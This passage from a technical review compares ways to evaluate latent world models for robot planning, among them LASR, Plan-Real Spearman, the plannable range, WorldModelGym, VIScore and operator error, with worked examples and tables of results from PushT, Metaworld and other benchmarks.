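|---|---|---|---|
| DiLA | 0.750 | 0.688 | 65.6% |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 0.860 | 48.6% |
| LAPA | 0.922 | 0.831 | 50.4% |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 1.010 | 25.4% |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 0.988 | 26.8% |

In the simulation, ranking the models by LASR gives the same order as ranking them by their executed actions. But the averages obscure a failure on a peg-insertion task, where the three best models all scored above 1.

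A vector can also get a good LASR by encoding the outcome rather than the action, because the models receive the frame after the action as well as the one before. When Zhou and colleagues used the next frame as the vector, it narrowly passed all ten of their comparisons, with an average of 0.985. In another test, they kept the actions the same but moved an object before rendering the final frame. DiLA's score rose from 0.744 to 0.989, so its vector had responded strongly to where the object ended up. ATM has the same weakness on real transitions, because those transitions include the latent of the later frame.

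LASR did not predict how well a robot policy worked. Zhou and colleagues ran UniVLA's own policy for 500 episodes and found a correlation of −0.16 between LASR and success (95% interval −0.60 to 0.39). The policy succeeded 477 times, which left little variation to predict, so this is weak evidence against a link. They still advise against using LASR as a fine-grained measure of policy success.

### Reading actions from generated latents

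LASR works on vectors inferred from real frames, so it can't show whether a world model's predictions preserve the action. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large set of real robot recordings. They trained the same kind of video diffusion model in the latent spaces of six existing image and video encoders. For each encoder, they trained an inverse-dynamics model on real latents, then applied it to latents the world model generated. This test is much like D_TP in ATM.

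The table gives the correlation between recovered and true actions, one step ahead. The last column shows how often a robot policy succeeded when it acted inside the world model, according to two vision-language models given the generated video. The first three encoders learned to reconstruct pixels, and the other three learned more abstract features.

| Encoder | Real latents | Generated latents | Policy success |
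|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.507 | 0.476 | 16.9% |
| VA-VAE | 0.549 | 0.545 | 17.5% |
| Cosmos | 0.626 | 0.581 | 24.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.772 | 0.697 | 32.5% |
| Web-DINO | 0.820 | 0.729 | 21.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 34.4% |

Actions are easier to recover with all three of the more abstract encoders, from both real and generated latents. The drop in recovery from real to generated latents is a poor guide on its own. It is smallest for VA-VAE, which has the second-lowest policy success, because its recovery from real latents starts lower. ATM's gap has the same limitation, which is a good reason to give it a small weight.

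Action recovery results also agree with those of a simple planning test. Nilaksh and colleagues used CEM to search for the four-step action sequence whose predicted latent was closest to a real one, then measured how far that sequence was from the true actions. This test ranked the six encoders in the same order as four-step action recovery, except that the bottom two were swapped. Some agreement is expected, though, because the two tests are closely related.

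The policy results are harder to interpret because the judges saw only generated video, so a high success rate doesn't establish that the policy would have succeeded on a real robot. Nilaksh and colleagues also trained larger world models and found that VAE and Cosmos caught up considerably on policy success but still lagged on action recovery. They attribute the improvement to sharper images, which help a policy that acts on them but not a planner that compares latents.

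## Does the model rank candidate plans in the right order?

Latent world models usually rank plans better than chance, but often only roughly. Ranking tests can detect models whose planning has failed, and they can reveal differences that linear probes miss. They are much less reliable for picking the best of several good planners.

These tests are a compromise between computing a statistic of the latent space and doing a full planning run. The tester gives the model a fixed set of action sequences, or plans, and checks whether the model's ranking of them matches the ranking by their actual outcomes. Most versions involve no search, so the result doesn't depend on how thoroughly a planner searches. The drawback is that the tester usually has to run each plan in a simulator to learn its actual outcome.

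### A five-plan example

Suppose two models score the same five plans for moving the block in PushT. Each model gives rank 1 to the plan whose last predicted latent is closest to the goal's latent.

| Plan | True distance left | True rank | Model 1's rank | d² | Model 2's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
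| D | 14 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Here d is the difference between the model's rank and the true rank. For n plans without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Model 1 has a correlation of 1 − 48/120 = 0.6 and Model 2 has 1 − 120/120 = 0, but only Model 2 picks the best plan. The correlation gives mistakes among the worst plans the same weight as mistakes among the best, while planning depends mostly on ranking the best plans correctly.

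The correlation can also fall when the model hasn't changed. If a search keeps only the three plans Model 1 ranks highest (C, A and B, in that order), the correlation among them is −0.5. Model 1 correctly ranked D and E low, but the search has removed them, leaving only the comparisons that are hard for the model.

### Plan-Real Spearman

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* turns this into a test called Plan-Real Spearman:

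1. Take a starting picture and a later goal picture from a held-out recording.
2. Draw 64 random plans from a standard Gaussian, the distribution with which CEM starts its search.
3. Roll each plan out through the model and record its latent cost.
4. Execute each plan in the simulator from the same start, and measure the distance between the final state and the goal state.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of 64 numbers, and average it over 30 pairs of start and goal.

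CEM-stage Spearman is the same comparison made during an actual search, using 15 pairs. The plans come from the first round, the middle of the search and the final elites.

The paper applied both measures to the five PushT models it had probed. The probes had picked out the collapsed model but could hardly tell the four working ones apart:

| Variant | Planning success | Plan-Real | CEM, first round | CEM, middle | CEM, elites |
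|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 49% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| With an inverse-dynamics head | 64% | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| With four heads | 71% | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| With inverse-dynamics and goal-action heads | 93% | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Without the anti-collapse term | 2% | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 |

Plan-Real Spearman distinguishes the collapsed model from LeWorldModel, and LeWorldModel from the three variants with extra heads. The probes distinguished only the first pair. Plan-Real Spearman doesn't distinguish the three variants from one another, although their success rates range from 64% to 93%. Their averages are 0.41 to 0.42, each with a standard error of about 0.04, so the differences are too small to be meaningful.

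One possible reason is that the paper measures real distance on PushT by adding up squared errors in the pusher's position and velocity and the block's position and angle, without weighting them. A block turned 90 degrees the wrong way adds only 1.57 (in radians) to the distance. Under the official rule, a plan can succeed with a position error of up to 20, but it fails if the block is more than 20 degrees out. If the best variant is better mainly at turning the block, the improvement would hardly change the measured distance.

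The absolute values also depend on which starts and goals the tester picks. The paper measured random plans on three samples of different sizes. LeWorldModel scored 0.28, 0.34 and 0.40, and the best variant scored 0.41, 0.48 and 0.54 on the same samples. The difference was always 0.13 or 0.14, so it is much more stable than either model's score, as long as both models are tested on the same starts and goals.

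Reacher offers less to compare. All the working variants scored between 0.50 and 0.52 there, with success rates between 78% and 84%.

As with the learned scorers described earlier, ranking plans better doesn't always make planning more successful. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* reports that the learned step-count cost from Li and colleagues improved the ranking of PushT plans more clearly than it improved planning.

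### Why agreement falls as the search narrows

In the table above, the correlation drops to about zero among the elites for every model, including the one that succeeds 93% of the time. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* explains this with a simple bound. Suppose the encoder never shrinks a real distance by more than a factor μ or stretches it by more than a factor L, and the predictor's final error is at most ε. Then

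μ × real cost − ε ≤ latent cost ≤ L × real cost + ε

(Latent cost here is the plain distance, not its square, which doesn't affect the order.) The model is certain to rank plan i ahead of a worse plan j if

μ × cost of j > L × cost of i + 2ε

With μ = 0.9, L = 1.1 and ε = 1, the model is sure to rank a plan that ends 10 units from the goal above one that ends 20 units away, since 18 is more than 13. It isn't sure to rank it above one that ends 12 units away, since 10.8 is less than 13. Early in a search, most comparisons are between plans that differ enough to be ranked correctly. Later, the remaining plans are about equally good, and small errors can put them in any order.

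The paper doesn't estimate μ, L or ε for any real model, so the bound explains the pattern but doesn't predict where it will start. The drop also appears in other models. On PushT and PointMaze, *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* found that regret rose from 0.3 to 0.4 in the planner's first round to about 0.6 in the last. On Reacher, however, LeWorldModel still had a correlation of 0.22 among the elites.

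A correlation near zero at the end of a search therefore does not indicate a bad model. The first-round correlation is more useful for comparing models, and is essentially the same measure as Plan-Real Spearman.

### When there is nothing to rank

Ranking tests need plans that lead to different outcomes. On OGBench-Cube, random movements of the robot arm often miss the cube. In some sets of 64 plans, 63 left the cube in exactly the same place, so the paper reports no rank correlations for that task.

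A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving every plan nearly the same score. In the paper's experiment without LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term, the highest latent cost in a set of random plans was about 1.005 times the lowest, compared with 3 to 30 times normally. A tester can check this ratio without executing any plans, and it would have been enough to reject the collapsed model.

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in an ordinary LeWorldModel with its anti-collapse term in place. Their benchmark, SLIM, has several small objects instead of one large block, so most actions change very little of the picture. The model succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. Its latent costs for 1,000 random plans had a standard deviation of only 0.1% of their mean, so the planner had very little basis for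 choosing among the plans.

Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised success on SLIM to 35%. The improved model ranked sampled plans with a Spearman correlation of 0.84, twice the figure for the PushT model that succeeds 93% of the time. Random plans on SLIM move the pusher around but shift a typical object by only about a pixel, so the test probably measures how well the model tracks the pusher. The model succeeded in 99% of trials that only required moving the pusher, but in 24%, 16% and 0% of trials at the three levels of pushing. A higher rank correlation on one task than on another is therefore no reason to expect better planning.

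Strohm and colleagues also propose a check that needs only logged data. They feed 32 random actions into the predictor from the same latent, then divide the variance of the predicted latents by their average squared distance from the starting latent. A value near zero means the prediction barely depends on the action. Of the 28 configurations they trained, every one that scored below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that value, success ranged from 1% to 83%, so the check can rule out a model but can't rank the ones that pass.

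### How far away can the goal be?

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tests the ranking without executing the candidate plans. It assumes that an expert's recorded actions are better than random ones, and checks whether the model ranks them higher.

The tester picks a point in an expert's recording and takes the expert's actions over the next five steps, along with 100 random alternatives. The target is the expert's observation L steps later. The model rolls out each sequence for K steps, and the sequence's score is the smallest cosine distance between its predicted latent at any step and the target's latent. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences with a lower score than the expert's. It is 0 if no random sequence scores lower and about 50 if the ranking is random.

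The plannable range is the largest tested L at which the average percentile is 10 or less. The paper tested targets 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps away, so a range of 10 means the model passed at 10 steps and failed at 20.

Each model in the study combines a frozen image or video encoder with a predictor trained on Metaworld. On four tasks with doors and drawers, using five-step rollouts, the range was 10 steps for V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv2, and 5 for V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism. Across the sixteen main tasks, the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish, so the longest range covers only about a third of a typical task.

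A predictor 81 times larger had a lower prediction loss but the same range. What did extend it was a longer rollout. These are the expert percentiles for V-JEPA 2.1:

| Steps in the rollout | Target 5 steps away | Target 10 steps away | Target 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In a drawer-closing task with a target 20 steps away, the model scored 75% of random action sequences above the expert's when it used a five-step rollout, and none when it used a 20-step rollout. A good plan sometimes starts by moving away from the target, and a short rollout ends before the plan moves back toward it.

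The plannable range therefore depends on both the model and the planner setting. V-JEPA 2.1 passed at 20 steps, the farthest target in the test, once its rollout reached that far, so "10 steps" is not a limit on how far ahead the model can predict.

Random alternatives also become too easy to rule out in longer rollouts. At 20 steps, all five encoders ranked the expert's actions ahead of nearly every random sequence. To separate the encoders, the paper used alternatives made by adding moderate noise to the expert's actions. V-JEPA 2.1 did best, with a percentile of 13, and VideoPrism did worst, with 35. DINOv2, the best encoder in the five-step test, fell to fourth. Some of the noisy sequences may be as good as the original, though, in which case the test penalizes a model for preferring them.

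### Real robots, and a perfect predictor

The test needs only recordings, so it also works on real robots. The paper applied it to 2,958 episodes from BridgeData V2, a collection of WidowX robot arm recordings. The range was between 0 and 5 steps, and five steps in this data last one second. The released V-JEPA 2-AC ranked the recorded actions higher when the target was one step away, but its rankings were close to chance at ten steps. This is a harsh test because the model was trained on a different robot. The recordings also have no success labels, which weakens the assumption that the recorded actions are good.

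The paper then replaced the learned model with the real simulator and planned on all sixteen Metaworld tasks. The simulator gave the exact outcome of each five-step plan, and the planner scored that outcome by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. This succeeded in 92% of episodes with targets five steps ahead, but only 41% with targets twenty steps ahead. Planning with the learned model succeeded in 40% of episodes with targets twenty steps ahead.

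This is strong evidence that planning with a short rollout and a distant target fails even when the predictions are perfect. It doesn't show that the learned model predicts as well as the simulator. On eight of the tasks, lengthening the rollout to 20 steps with the same total computation raised success from 4% to 46% with the simulator, but only from 17% to 29% with the learned model. The quality of the model mattered once the rollout was long enough, although the two planners also used different distances.

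A similar control on LeWorldModel suggests that the problem is the distance measure itself. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), the simulator executed every candidate plan, and scoring the plans by paths between neighbouring latents still worked better than scoring them by straight-line latent distance.

### Does the plannable range predict success?

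*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* used the range to predict planning success on eight more tasks. It predicted a success rate of at least 95% if the range was above zero and at most 30% if the range was zero. Seven of the eight predictions were correct.

Four of these tasks were close variants of the training tasks, and the other four involved new objects or movements. The paper reports that its planner succeeded 98.8% of the time on the close variants and 10% on the new tasks. With 20 episodes per task, those averages mean that all four variants reached at least 95% and at most one new task exceeded 30%. If these are the same runs, guessing that familiar tasks would succeed and new ones would fail would also have been right for at least seven of the eight tasks. The range may well contain more information than whether a task is familiar, but this result doesn't establish that.

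### The two versions of WorldModelGym

Reka has published two different tests under the name WorldModelGym. The first, from June 2026, is the one described earlier. An agent acts on the frames that the world model predicts, and the model never has to compare plans.

Reka trains the agent beforehand and uses the same one for every model. An agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid the situations the model gets wrong, which would hide the errors. The agent also has to be competent, because a random agent earns the same reward whatever it sees. The first version had 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 from Metaworld.

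The second version is a ranking test. It had replaced the first by 2 July, when API Evangelist's *World Model Gym* (2026), a short notice, described it. The model receives eight frames of history and a menu of five action sequences, four that look alike and one random. It predicts the total reward of each, and the test selects the sequence with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five in the real environment, so it can score the choice immediately:

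normalised regret = (best reward − reward of the chosen sequence) / (best reward − reward of the random sequence)

Reka's example is a Metaworld task in which a robot arm has to press a button:

| Sequence chosen | Real reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 620 | 0 |
| Second | 272 | 0.59 |
| Third | 265 | 0.60 |
| Fourth | 211 | 0.70 |
| Random | 33 | 1 |

Reka misleadingly labels a regret of 1 as "no better than random". A model that chose blindly from these candidates would average 0.58, and one that ruled out only the random sequence and chose blindly among the rest would average 0.47. A score of 0.5 would therefore be very weak evidence that a model can tell the similar plans apart. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* uses a better scale, dividing regret by that of an average candidate so that 1 corresponds to blind choice.

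The two versions can also be used on different models. The first works for any model that can output frames, even if it doesn't predict reward. That includes the pixel-only video generators that Reka criticised planning benchmarks for excluding. The second needs reward predictions but no frames, so it works for purely latent models that predict reward, but not for video generators that don't. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 already predict reward. LeWorldModel does not, so a tester would have to fit an extra network to its latents, and errors in that network would count against the model.

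Neither announcement gives a score for any world model or compares the scores with planning success. A public leaderboard opened on 28 July 2026. Reka also develops models. Its head of world models, Mateusz Malinowski, says in Reka's interview *Can the models choose the correct action in the real world?* that benchmarks can guide how the company builds its next models. A company in that position could choose tasks that suit its own models. Open submissions and a fixed scoring rule reduce this risk, but results from other groups would be more convincing than Reka's own.

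### How well do ranking tests answer the three complaints?

Ranking tests partly answer the complaint that tests are model-specific. A rank correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the latent space, so testers can use it to compare LeWorldModel with DINO-WM directly, which they can't do with raw prediction errors. But each test still requires the model to supply some way of scoring plans, such as a distance to a goal latent or a predicted reward.

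They help more with opacity, because search and replanning no longer affect the result. A low Plan-Real score could still come from either poor distances or poor predictions. To find out which, the tester can encode the final pictures from the simulator and rank the plans again with those latents. If the order improves, the predictions were the problem.

The saving in computation depends on the test. With the PushT settings, and plans of 25 moves:

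| Test of one model | Predictor steps | Simulator moves |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, 50 episodes | up to 4,500,000 | up to 2,500 |
| Plan-Real Spearman | 9,600 | 48,000 |
| CEM-stage Spearman | 675,000 | about 59,000 |

Plan-Real Spearman needs about 470 times fewer predictions than a planning test but about 19 times more simulator moves. This is worthwhile for a large model in a fast simulator, but impractical on a real robot, because nobody can return the robot to exactly the same state 64 times. Measuring the plannable range doesn't require executing any candidate plans. The Metaworld measurements took roughly 200,000 predictions per model, not much more than the paper's planner could use in one full-length episode.

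Plan-Real Spearman's random plans don't depend on the model, so a tester could save further work by executing all 1,920 once, storing the outcomes and reusing them for every later checkpoint, as Reka does with its menus. Plan-Real Spearman would then be a single-pass test. CEM-stage Spearman can't reuse outcomes this way, because each model's search produces its own plans.

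## Can one score cover the encoder, the predictor and the planner?

VIScore is the most thorough attempt at a single score for the encoder, the predictor and the planner. It tracks planning success across tasks much better than a linear probe does, and takes about seven seconds per checkpoint. But it tests the encoder only indirectly, and there is little evidence that it can be used to choose between finished models.

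### Three factors

Wu and colleagues built VIScore by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, which they call veracity, influence and sobriety:

VIScore = erf(d_tol / (2√2 σ_roll)) × min(m / 82, 1) × (1 − p̂)

Because the factors multiply, a high value for one can't make up for a value near zero in another.

Veracity compares the rollout error, σ_roll, with the precision the task requires. To measure σ_roll, the tester rolls the predictor forward for five blocks of recorded actions and takes the root-mean-square distance between the last predicted latent and the real one. The tolerance, d_tol, is the task's definition of success converted into a latent distance. In TwoRoom, the dot has to get within 16 pixels of its target, so the tester finds pairs of frames, up to five frames apart, between which the dot moved about 16 pixels, and takes the median distance between their latents.

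The error function, erf, turns the ratio into a number between 0 and 1. If the errors were one-dimensional and Gaussian, veracity would be the share of them smaller than half the tolerance. Real errors may not meet those conditions, but the exact function matters little, since two alternatives changed VIScore's correlation with planning success by at most 0.015. Dividing by d_tol matters more, because it removes the dependence on latent scale that makes raw prediction errors hard to compare.

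Influence measures how many different futures an agent's actions can bring about, and builds on the idea of empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as a combination of how much an agent can affect the world and how much of that effect it can perceive. The formula is

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the action and the later state, meaning how much the state reveals about the action. The agent draws its actions from the distribution p(a). *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out that the value is zero if every action leads to the same next state. If k actions lead to k clearly different states, the value is ln k nats.

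VIScore uses a simpler estimate. At each of 32 recorded moments, the tester perturbs the recorded actions in 64 ways and rolls each version out. Let S be the covariance of the resulting changes in the final latent, and E the covariance of the predictor's errors over the same number of steps. Then

m = ½ log det(I + E⁻¹S) = ½ Σ log(1 + λ_i)

where λ_i is the variance that actions produce in one direction, divided by the variance of the errors in that direction. A PushT plan contains 50 numbers. If each of them moved the latent in its own direction, with 26 times as much variance as the errors there, m would be about 82 nats.

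This estimate fixes the distribution of actions instead of searching for the best distribution, which can greatly change the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the agent picks among them uniformly at random, the mutual information is only 0.06 nats, because it rarely picks the one action that leads to a different state. True empowerment, which uses the best distribution, is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. VIScore could similarly give little weight to a rare but important action.

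Wu and colleagues cap influence at 82 nats because more empowerment eventually stops helping. On PushT, the correlation between empowerment and planning success was 0.82 below 129 nats and 0.31 above. The threshold was 65 nats on Reacher and 59 in TwoRoom, so a single cap is a compromise. With the cap at 82, 86% of the PushT checkpoints used for tuning get the same maximum influence score. But any cap from 55 to 129 nats would have led to the same conclusions.

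Sobriety measures how easily a search can exploit the model's errors. The tester takes 64 moments from expert recordings and, for each, sets the goal to the latent actually reached after the expert's next five blocks of actions. A small CEM search, with four rounds of 128 candidates, then looks for actions whose predicted latent is closer to that goal than the one the model predicts for the expert's actions. The share of moments at which the search finds such actions is p̂.

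In a deterministic simulator, no action can beat the expert's, because the expert landed exactly on the goal. Any apparent improvement must come from an error in the model. Some of these errors are harmless. In open space, the same moves in a different order lead to the same place, so the search may have found another plan that works. A tiny improvement also counts as much as a large one, and a longer search would find more improvements.

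The task alone doesn't determine the main cause of failure. On PushT, failures usually came from the search, but Jia and colleagues found that quantizing the models (storing their parameters less precisely) made scoring the main cause.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's tolerance is twice its rollout error, its empowerment is 60 nats, and the search finds an imagined improvement at 10 of the 64 moments.

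| Factor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Veracity | erf(2 / (2√2)) | 0.68 |
| Influence | 60 / 82 | 0.73 |
| Sobriety | 1 − 10/64 | 0.84 |
| VIScore | 0.68 × 0.73 × 0.84 | 0.42 |

Rollout error is the first thing to fix here. Halving it would raise veracity to 0.95 and the score to 0.59, even if the other factors stayed the same. Influence would probably rise too, because empowerment is a count of futures relative to the size of the prediction errors. The factors therefore overlap, and a bad predictor can lower all three.

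Converting a VIScore into a planning success rate requires a separate curve fitted to real planning results, so a score of 0.42 doesn't mean that planning will succeed 42% of the time.

### How well it tracks planning success

Wu and colleagues scored checkpoints from every training epoch and split them by training run. They used 137 checkpoints from 14 runs to choose the cap, the method of estimating the tolerance and the curve for converting scores. The main test used 103 checkpoints from 33 other runs, with three evaluation seeds each. Checkpoints from neighbouring epochs of a run are nearly identical, so a random split would have put near-copies of the test checkpoints into the tuning set.

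Two further tests kept all these choices fixed. One covered 23 checkpoints from four other methods of training world models, and the other covered 20 checkpoints from two runs on an unfamiliar maze task.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and planning success, with all tasks in a test pooled. The calibration error is in brackets. It is the gap, in percentage points, between the success rate read off the curve and the actual rate. The last row shows the error from guessing the same success rate for every checkpoint.

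| Measure | Tuning runs | Held-out runs | Other methods | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness | 0.33 (40.4) | −0.08 (19.8) | 0.22 (17.4) | 0.66 (31.2) |
| Linear probe for the state, R² | 0.77 (14.5) | 0.61 (27.6) | 0.32 (16.1) | 0.75 (45.4) |
| Empowerment, uncapped | 0.40 (23.1) | 0.49 (15.6) | 0.12 (12.0) | 0.87 (9.2) |
| VIScore | 0.88 (10.2) | 0.91 (7.0) | 0.75 (8.3) | 0.87 (11.5) |
| Constant guess | (24.4) | (18.2) | (11.3) | (41.7) |

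VIScore has the highest correlation in every test, although empowerment ties with it on the maze. On held-out runs its correlation is 0.91, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.93 that accounts for the similarity between checkpoints from the same run. VIScore is also the only measure that beats the constant guess in every test, though empowerment falls short in only one, by 0.7 points.

Pooling the tasks flatters any measure that puts the tasks themselves in the right order. If PushT checkpoints had both lower scores and lower success rates than Reacher checkpoints, the pooled correlation could be high even if the measure ordered the checkpoints within each task badly. The correlations within each task are therefore more relevant to someone choosing a checkpoint. These are for the held-out runs, with the tuning runs in brackets:

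| Measure | PushT | Reacher | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness | 0.38 (0.51) | −0.81 (0.13) | −0.74 (−0.67) |
| Linear probe for the state, R² | 0.38 (0.41) | 0.65 (0.74) | 0.71 (0.57) |
| Empowerment, uncapped | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.82 (0.86) | 0.86 (0.71) |
| VIScore | 0.84 (0.80) | 0.72 (0.83) | 0.83 (0.71) |

Within a task, VIScore has little or no advantage over empowerment. The difference was statistically insignificant in five of the six comparisons. VIScore's main advantage is that its scores are roughly comparable across tasks, and even this may depend on the sample. On their project page, Wu and colleagues report pooled correlations of 0.90 for VIScore and 0.82 for empowerment, a much smaller gap than in the paper.

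The result for other methods is harder to interpret because it covers only seven or eight checkpoints per task. That is too few for useful correlations within tasks, so some of the 0.75 may come from differences between the tasks.

The checkpoints also range from barely trained to fully trained, and it is easier to tell epoch 1 from epoch 10 than to choose between two finished models. When Wu and colleagues kept only late checkpoints, the success rates were too noisy to tell them apart. That noise isn't evidence against VIScore, but it means nobody has shown that VIScore can choose between finished models.

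Sobriety seems to account for much of the full score's correlation. On its own, it had a pooled correlation of 0.89 on the tuning runs and 0.88 on the maze, both slightly higher than the full score's. Wu and colleagues defend the product by noting that no single factor was best everywhere, while the product's correlation never fell below 0.75. They recommend reading the three factors separately to find out what is wrong with a model.

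### Other planners

A score that includes a CEM search might work only for CEM. To check, Wu and colleagues ran six planners on the same 36 checkpoints. For the gradient-based planners, they measured sobriety with a small gradient-based search. VIScore correlated positively with success for every planner on every task, with a median correlation of 0.67.

Pooling the tasks gave less consistent results. The correlation was 0.81 to 0.87 for CEM and three other planners, 0.51 for a planner that samples only once, and 0.12 for gradient descent from a single starting plan. Single-start gradient descent did 29 points worse than CEM on TwoRoom but only 4 points worse on Reacher. VIScore couldn't reflect this difference, since the models hadn't changed. Comparing scores across tasks therefore works only if the planner is about equally good at each task.

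VIScore doesn't apply to agents that plan without a predictor, such as policies that map a picture straight to an action, so those need a different test. *RACE* (2026), for instance, ranks checkpoints of a robot policy by comparing their predictions with recordings of successful attempts, without running the robot.

### What VIScore can miss

An encoder can be useless for a task and still get a perfect VIScore. The PushT encoder described earlier, which keeps the dot but drops the block, would get one if its predictor were exact. With no rollout error, veracity is 1 and influence reaches its cap. The expert's actions lead exactly to the goal latent, so no search can get closer to it, and sobriety is also 1. Real predictors make errors, so the score might partly detect such an encoder, but a probe for the block would be a much more direct test.

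The same argument applies to the squashed encoder and to any other encoder with misleading distances. VIScore uses goals that the expert reached within five blocks of actions, so it doesn't test whether latent distance keeps rising beyond that range. Singh's most accurate TwoRoom model reached only 26% of distant goals, but it might well have scored highly on VIScore. The standard planning test in Wu and colleagues' study used goals 25 moves away, so their results don't establish how well VIScore predicts success over longer distances.

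On OGBench-Cube, VIScore's correlation with success was −0.29 across 50 checkpoints. Wu and colleagues excluded the task from the pooled results and attribute the negative correlation to its all-or-nothing grip. An episode succeeds only if the gripper closes on the cube, and none of the three factors measures whether it does. Influence also can't distinguish the checkpoints on this task, because they are all above the cap.

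This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The success rates of the cube checkpoints differed by no more than the error in measuring one of them, so a correlation of −0.29 could arise from noise alone. Chen's action-recovery test, ATM, did well on this task with models whose success rates varied more. VIScore is worth trying on those models.

The fixed cap also causes a problem in the unfamiliar maze. A typical checkpoint there had only 20 nats of empowerment, which limits influence, and therefore the whole score, to 0.25. The score still ranked the maze checkpoints well, but a low VIScore on a new task doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad for that task.

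### What it takes to run

Computing VIScore takes about 7 seconds per checkpoint on one H100, a data-centre GPU, according to Wu and colleagues' project page. A planning test of 50 episodes takes at least 20 times as long, or over two minutes, which is consistent with Chen's figure of about three minutes for models like LeWorldModel.

The search for sobriety and the perturbed rollouts for influence need about 174,000 predictor steps, about 26 times fewer than a PushT planning test in which the agent executes each plan in full. Wu and colleagues report a saving of two orders of magnitude, which would fit a test in which the agent replans after every block of moves.

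The saving would be more valuable for large models like DINO-WM, but the evidence doesn't cover them. The only related model in the study replaced DINO-WM's grid of vectors with a single vector. The covariance matrices for a full grid would have tens of thousands of rows, so using them would probably require compressing the latents first.

VIScore also needs more than a log of pictures and actions. The tester has to know how precisely the task must be done, and needs the true states, the same labels a linear probe uses, to convert that tolerance into a latent distance. The requirement for expert actions is loose, because any recorded action is a perfect way of reaching the state it led to. Expert recordings mainly ensure that the test covers the situations that matter for the task.

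Other researchers can check the results fairly easily because Wu and colleagues released the success rates from 3,104 planning tests and enough stored data to recompute their tables without a GPU. Repeating the tests would take about six and a half days at three minutes each. A new measure can be compared with VIScore on the same checkpoints. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same sample of recordings.

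### Operator error

Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, proposes a measure that covers the encoder and predictor and leaves out the planner. The tester chooses a set F of quantities that can be read from a latent. For each quantity φ, the error is

|φ(ẑ_{t+k}) − φ(z_{t+k})| / σ_φ

where σ_φ is the standard deviation of φ across the real outcomes. The operator error is the root mean square over all the quantities and recorded moments. For TD-MPC2, F contains the reward and value that the model itself predicts, plus the 16 directions in which the latents vary most.

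Vakalis measured it on five sizes of TD-MPC2, using 1,500 recorded moments from a task where a simulated cheetah has to run. Return is the total reward per episode.

| Parameters | Return | Operator error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 |

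The rank correlation between operator error and return is −0.90, so models with more operator error tended to have lower returns. (The abstract describes this as a correlation with return loss, which would make it positive.) The correlation between ordinary reward error and return is only −0.30.

Five models would show a correlation this strong by chance about one time in 24. Vakalis's interval, −0.90 to −0.70, accounts for uncertainty about the recorded moments but not about which models were sampled. All five models also did poorly on a task with a maximum return of 1,000, so the result is little help in choosing among good models. On two other tasks, the largest model had low operator error and achieved returns of roughly 800 to 930. Across all combinations of task and model size, the correlation was weaker, at −0.49, after controlling for reward error.

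A simpler measure, reward error divided by the spread of the real rewards, did just as well. Vakalis found that its correlation with return was also −0.90, and combining reward and value in this way gave −1.00. Most of operator error's apparent advantage therefore came from normalisation. Its remaining advantage is that it also works for models that don't predict reward, such as LeWorldModel.

### Testing the encoder before blaming the predictor

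A high operator error could mean that the latent never contained the quantity, or that the predictor changed it wrongly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, also by Vakalis, separates these explanations with three checks:

1. Can a linear probe recover the quantity from the latents of real starting states?
2. When the simulator executes different actions from the same start, can the probe detect the real difference they make?
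3. Does the model predict that difference correctly?

The last check counts only if the model passes the other two. On the cheetah task, the quantity was the body's speed five steps later. Each model was tested on 96 groups of trials, each with three starting states and six comparisons between actions. The table gives R². In the last two columns, 0 means the model did no better than assuming that actions have no effect. PreJEPA is a predictor on top of the frozen DINOv2 encoder.

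| Task | Models | Current value | Real effect of actions | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3 LeWorldModel checkpoints | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
| Cheetah | 5 PreJEPA training runs | passed | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
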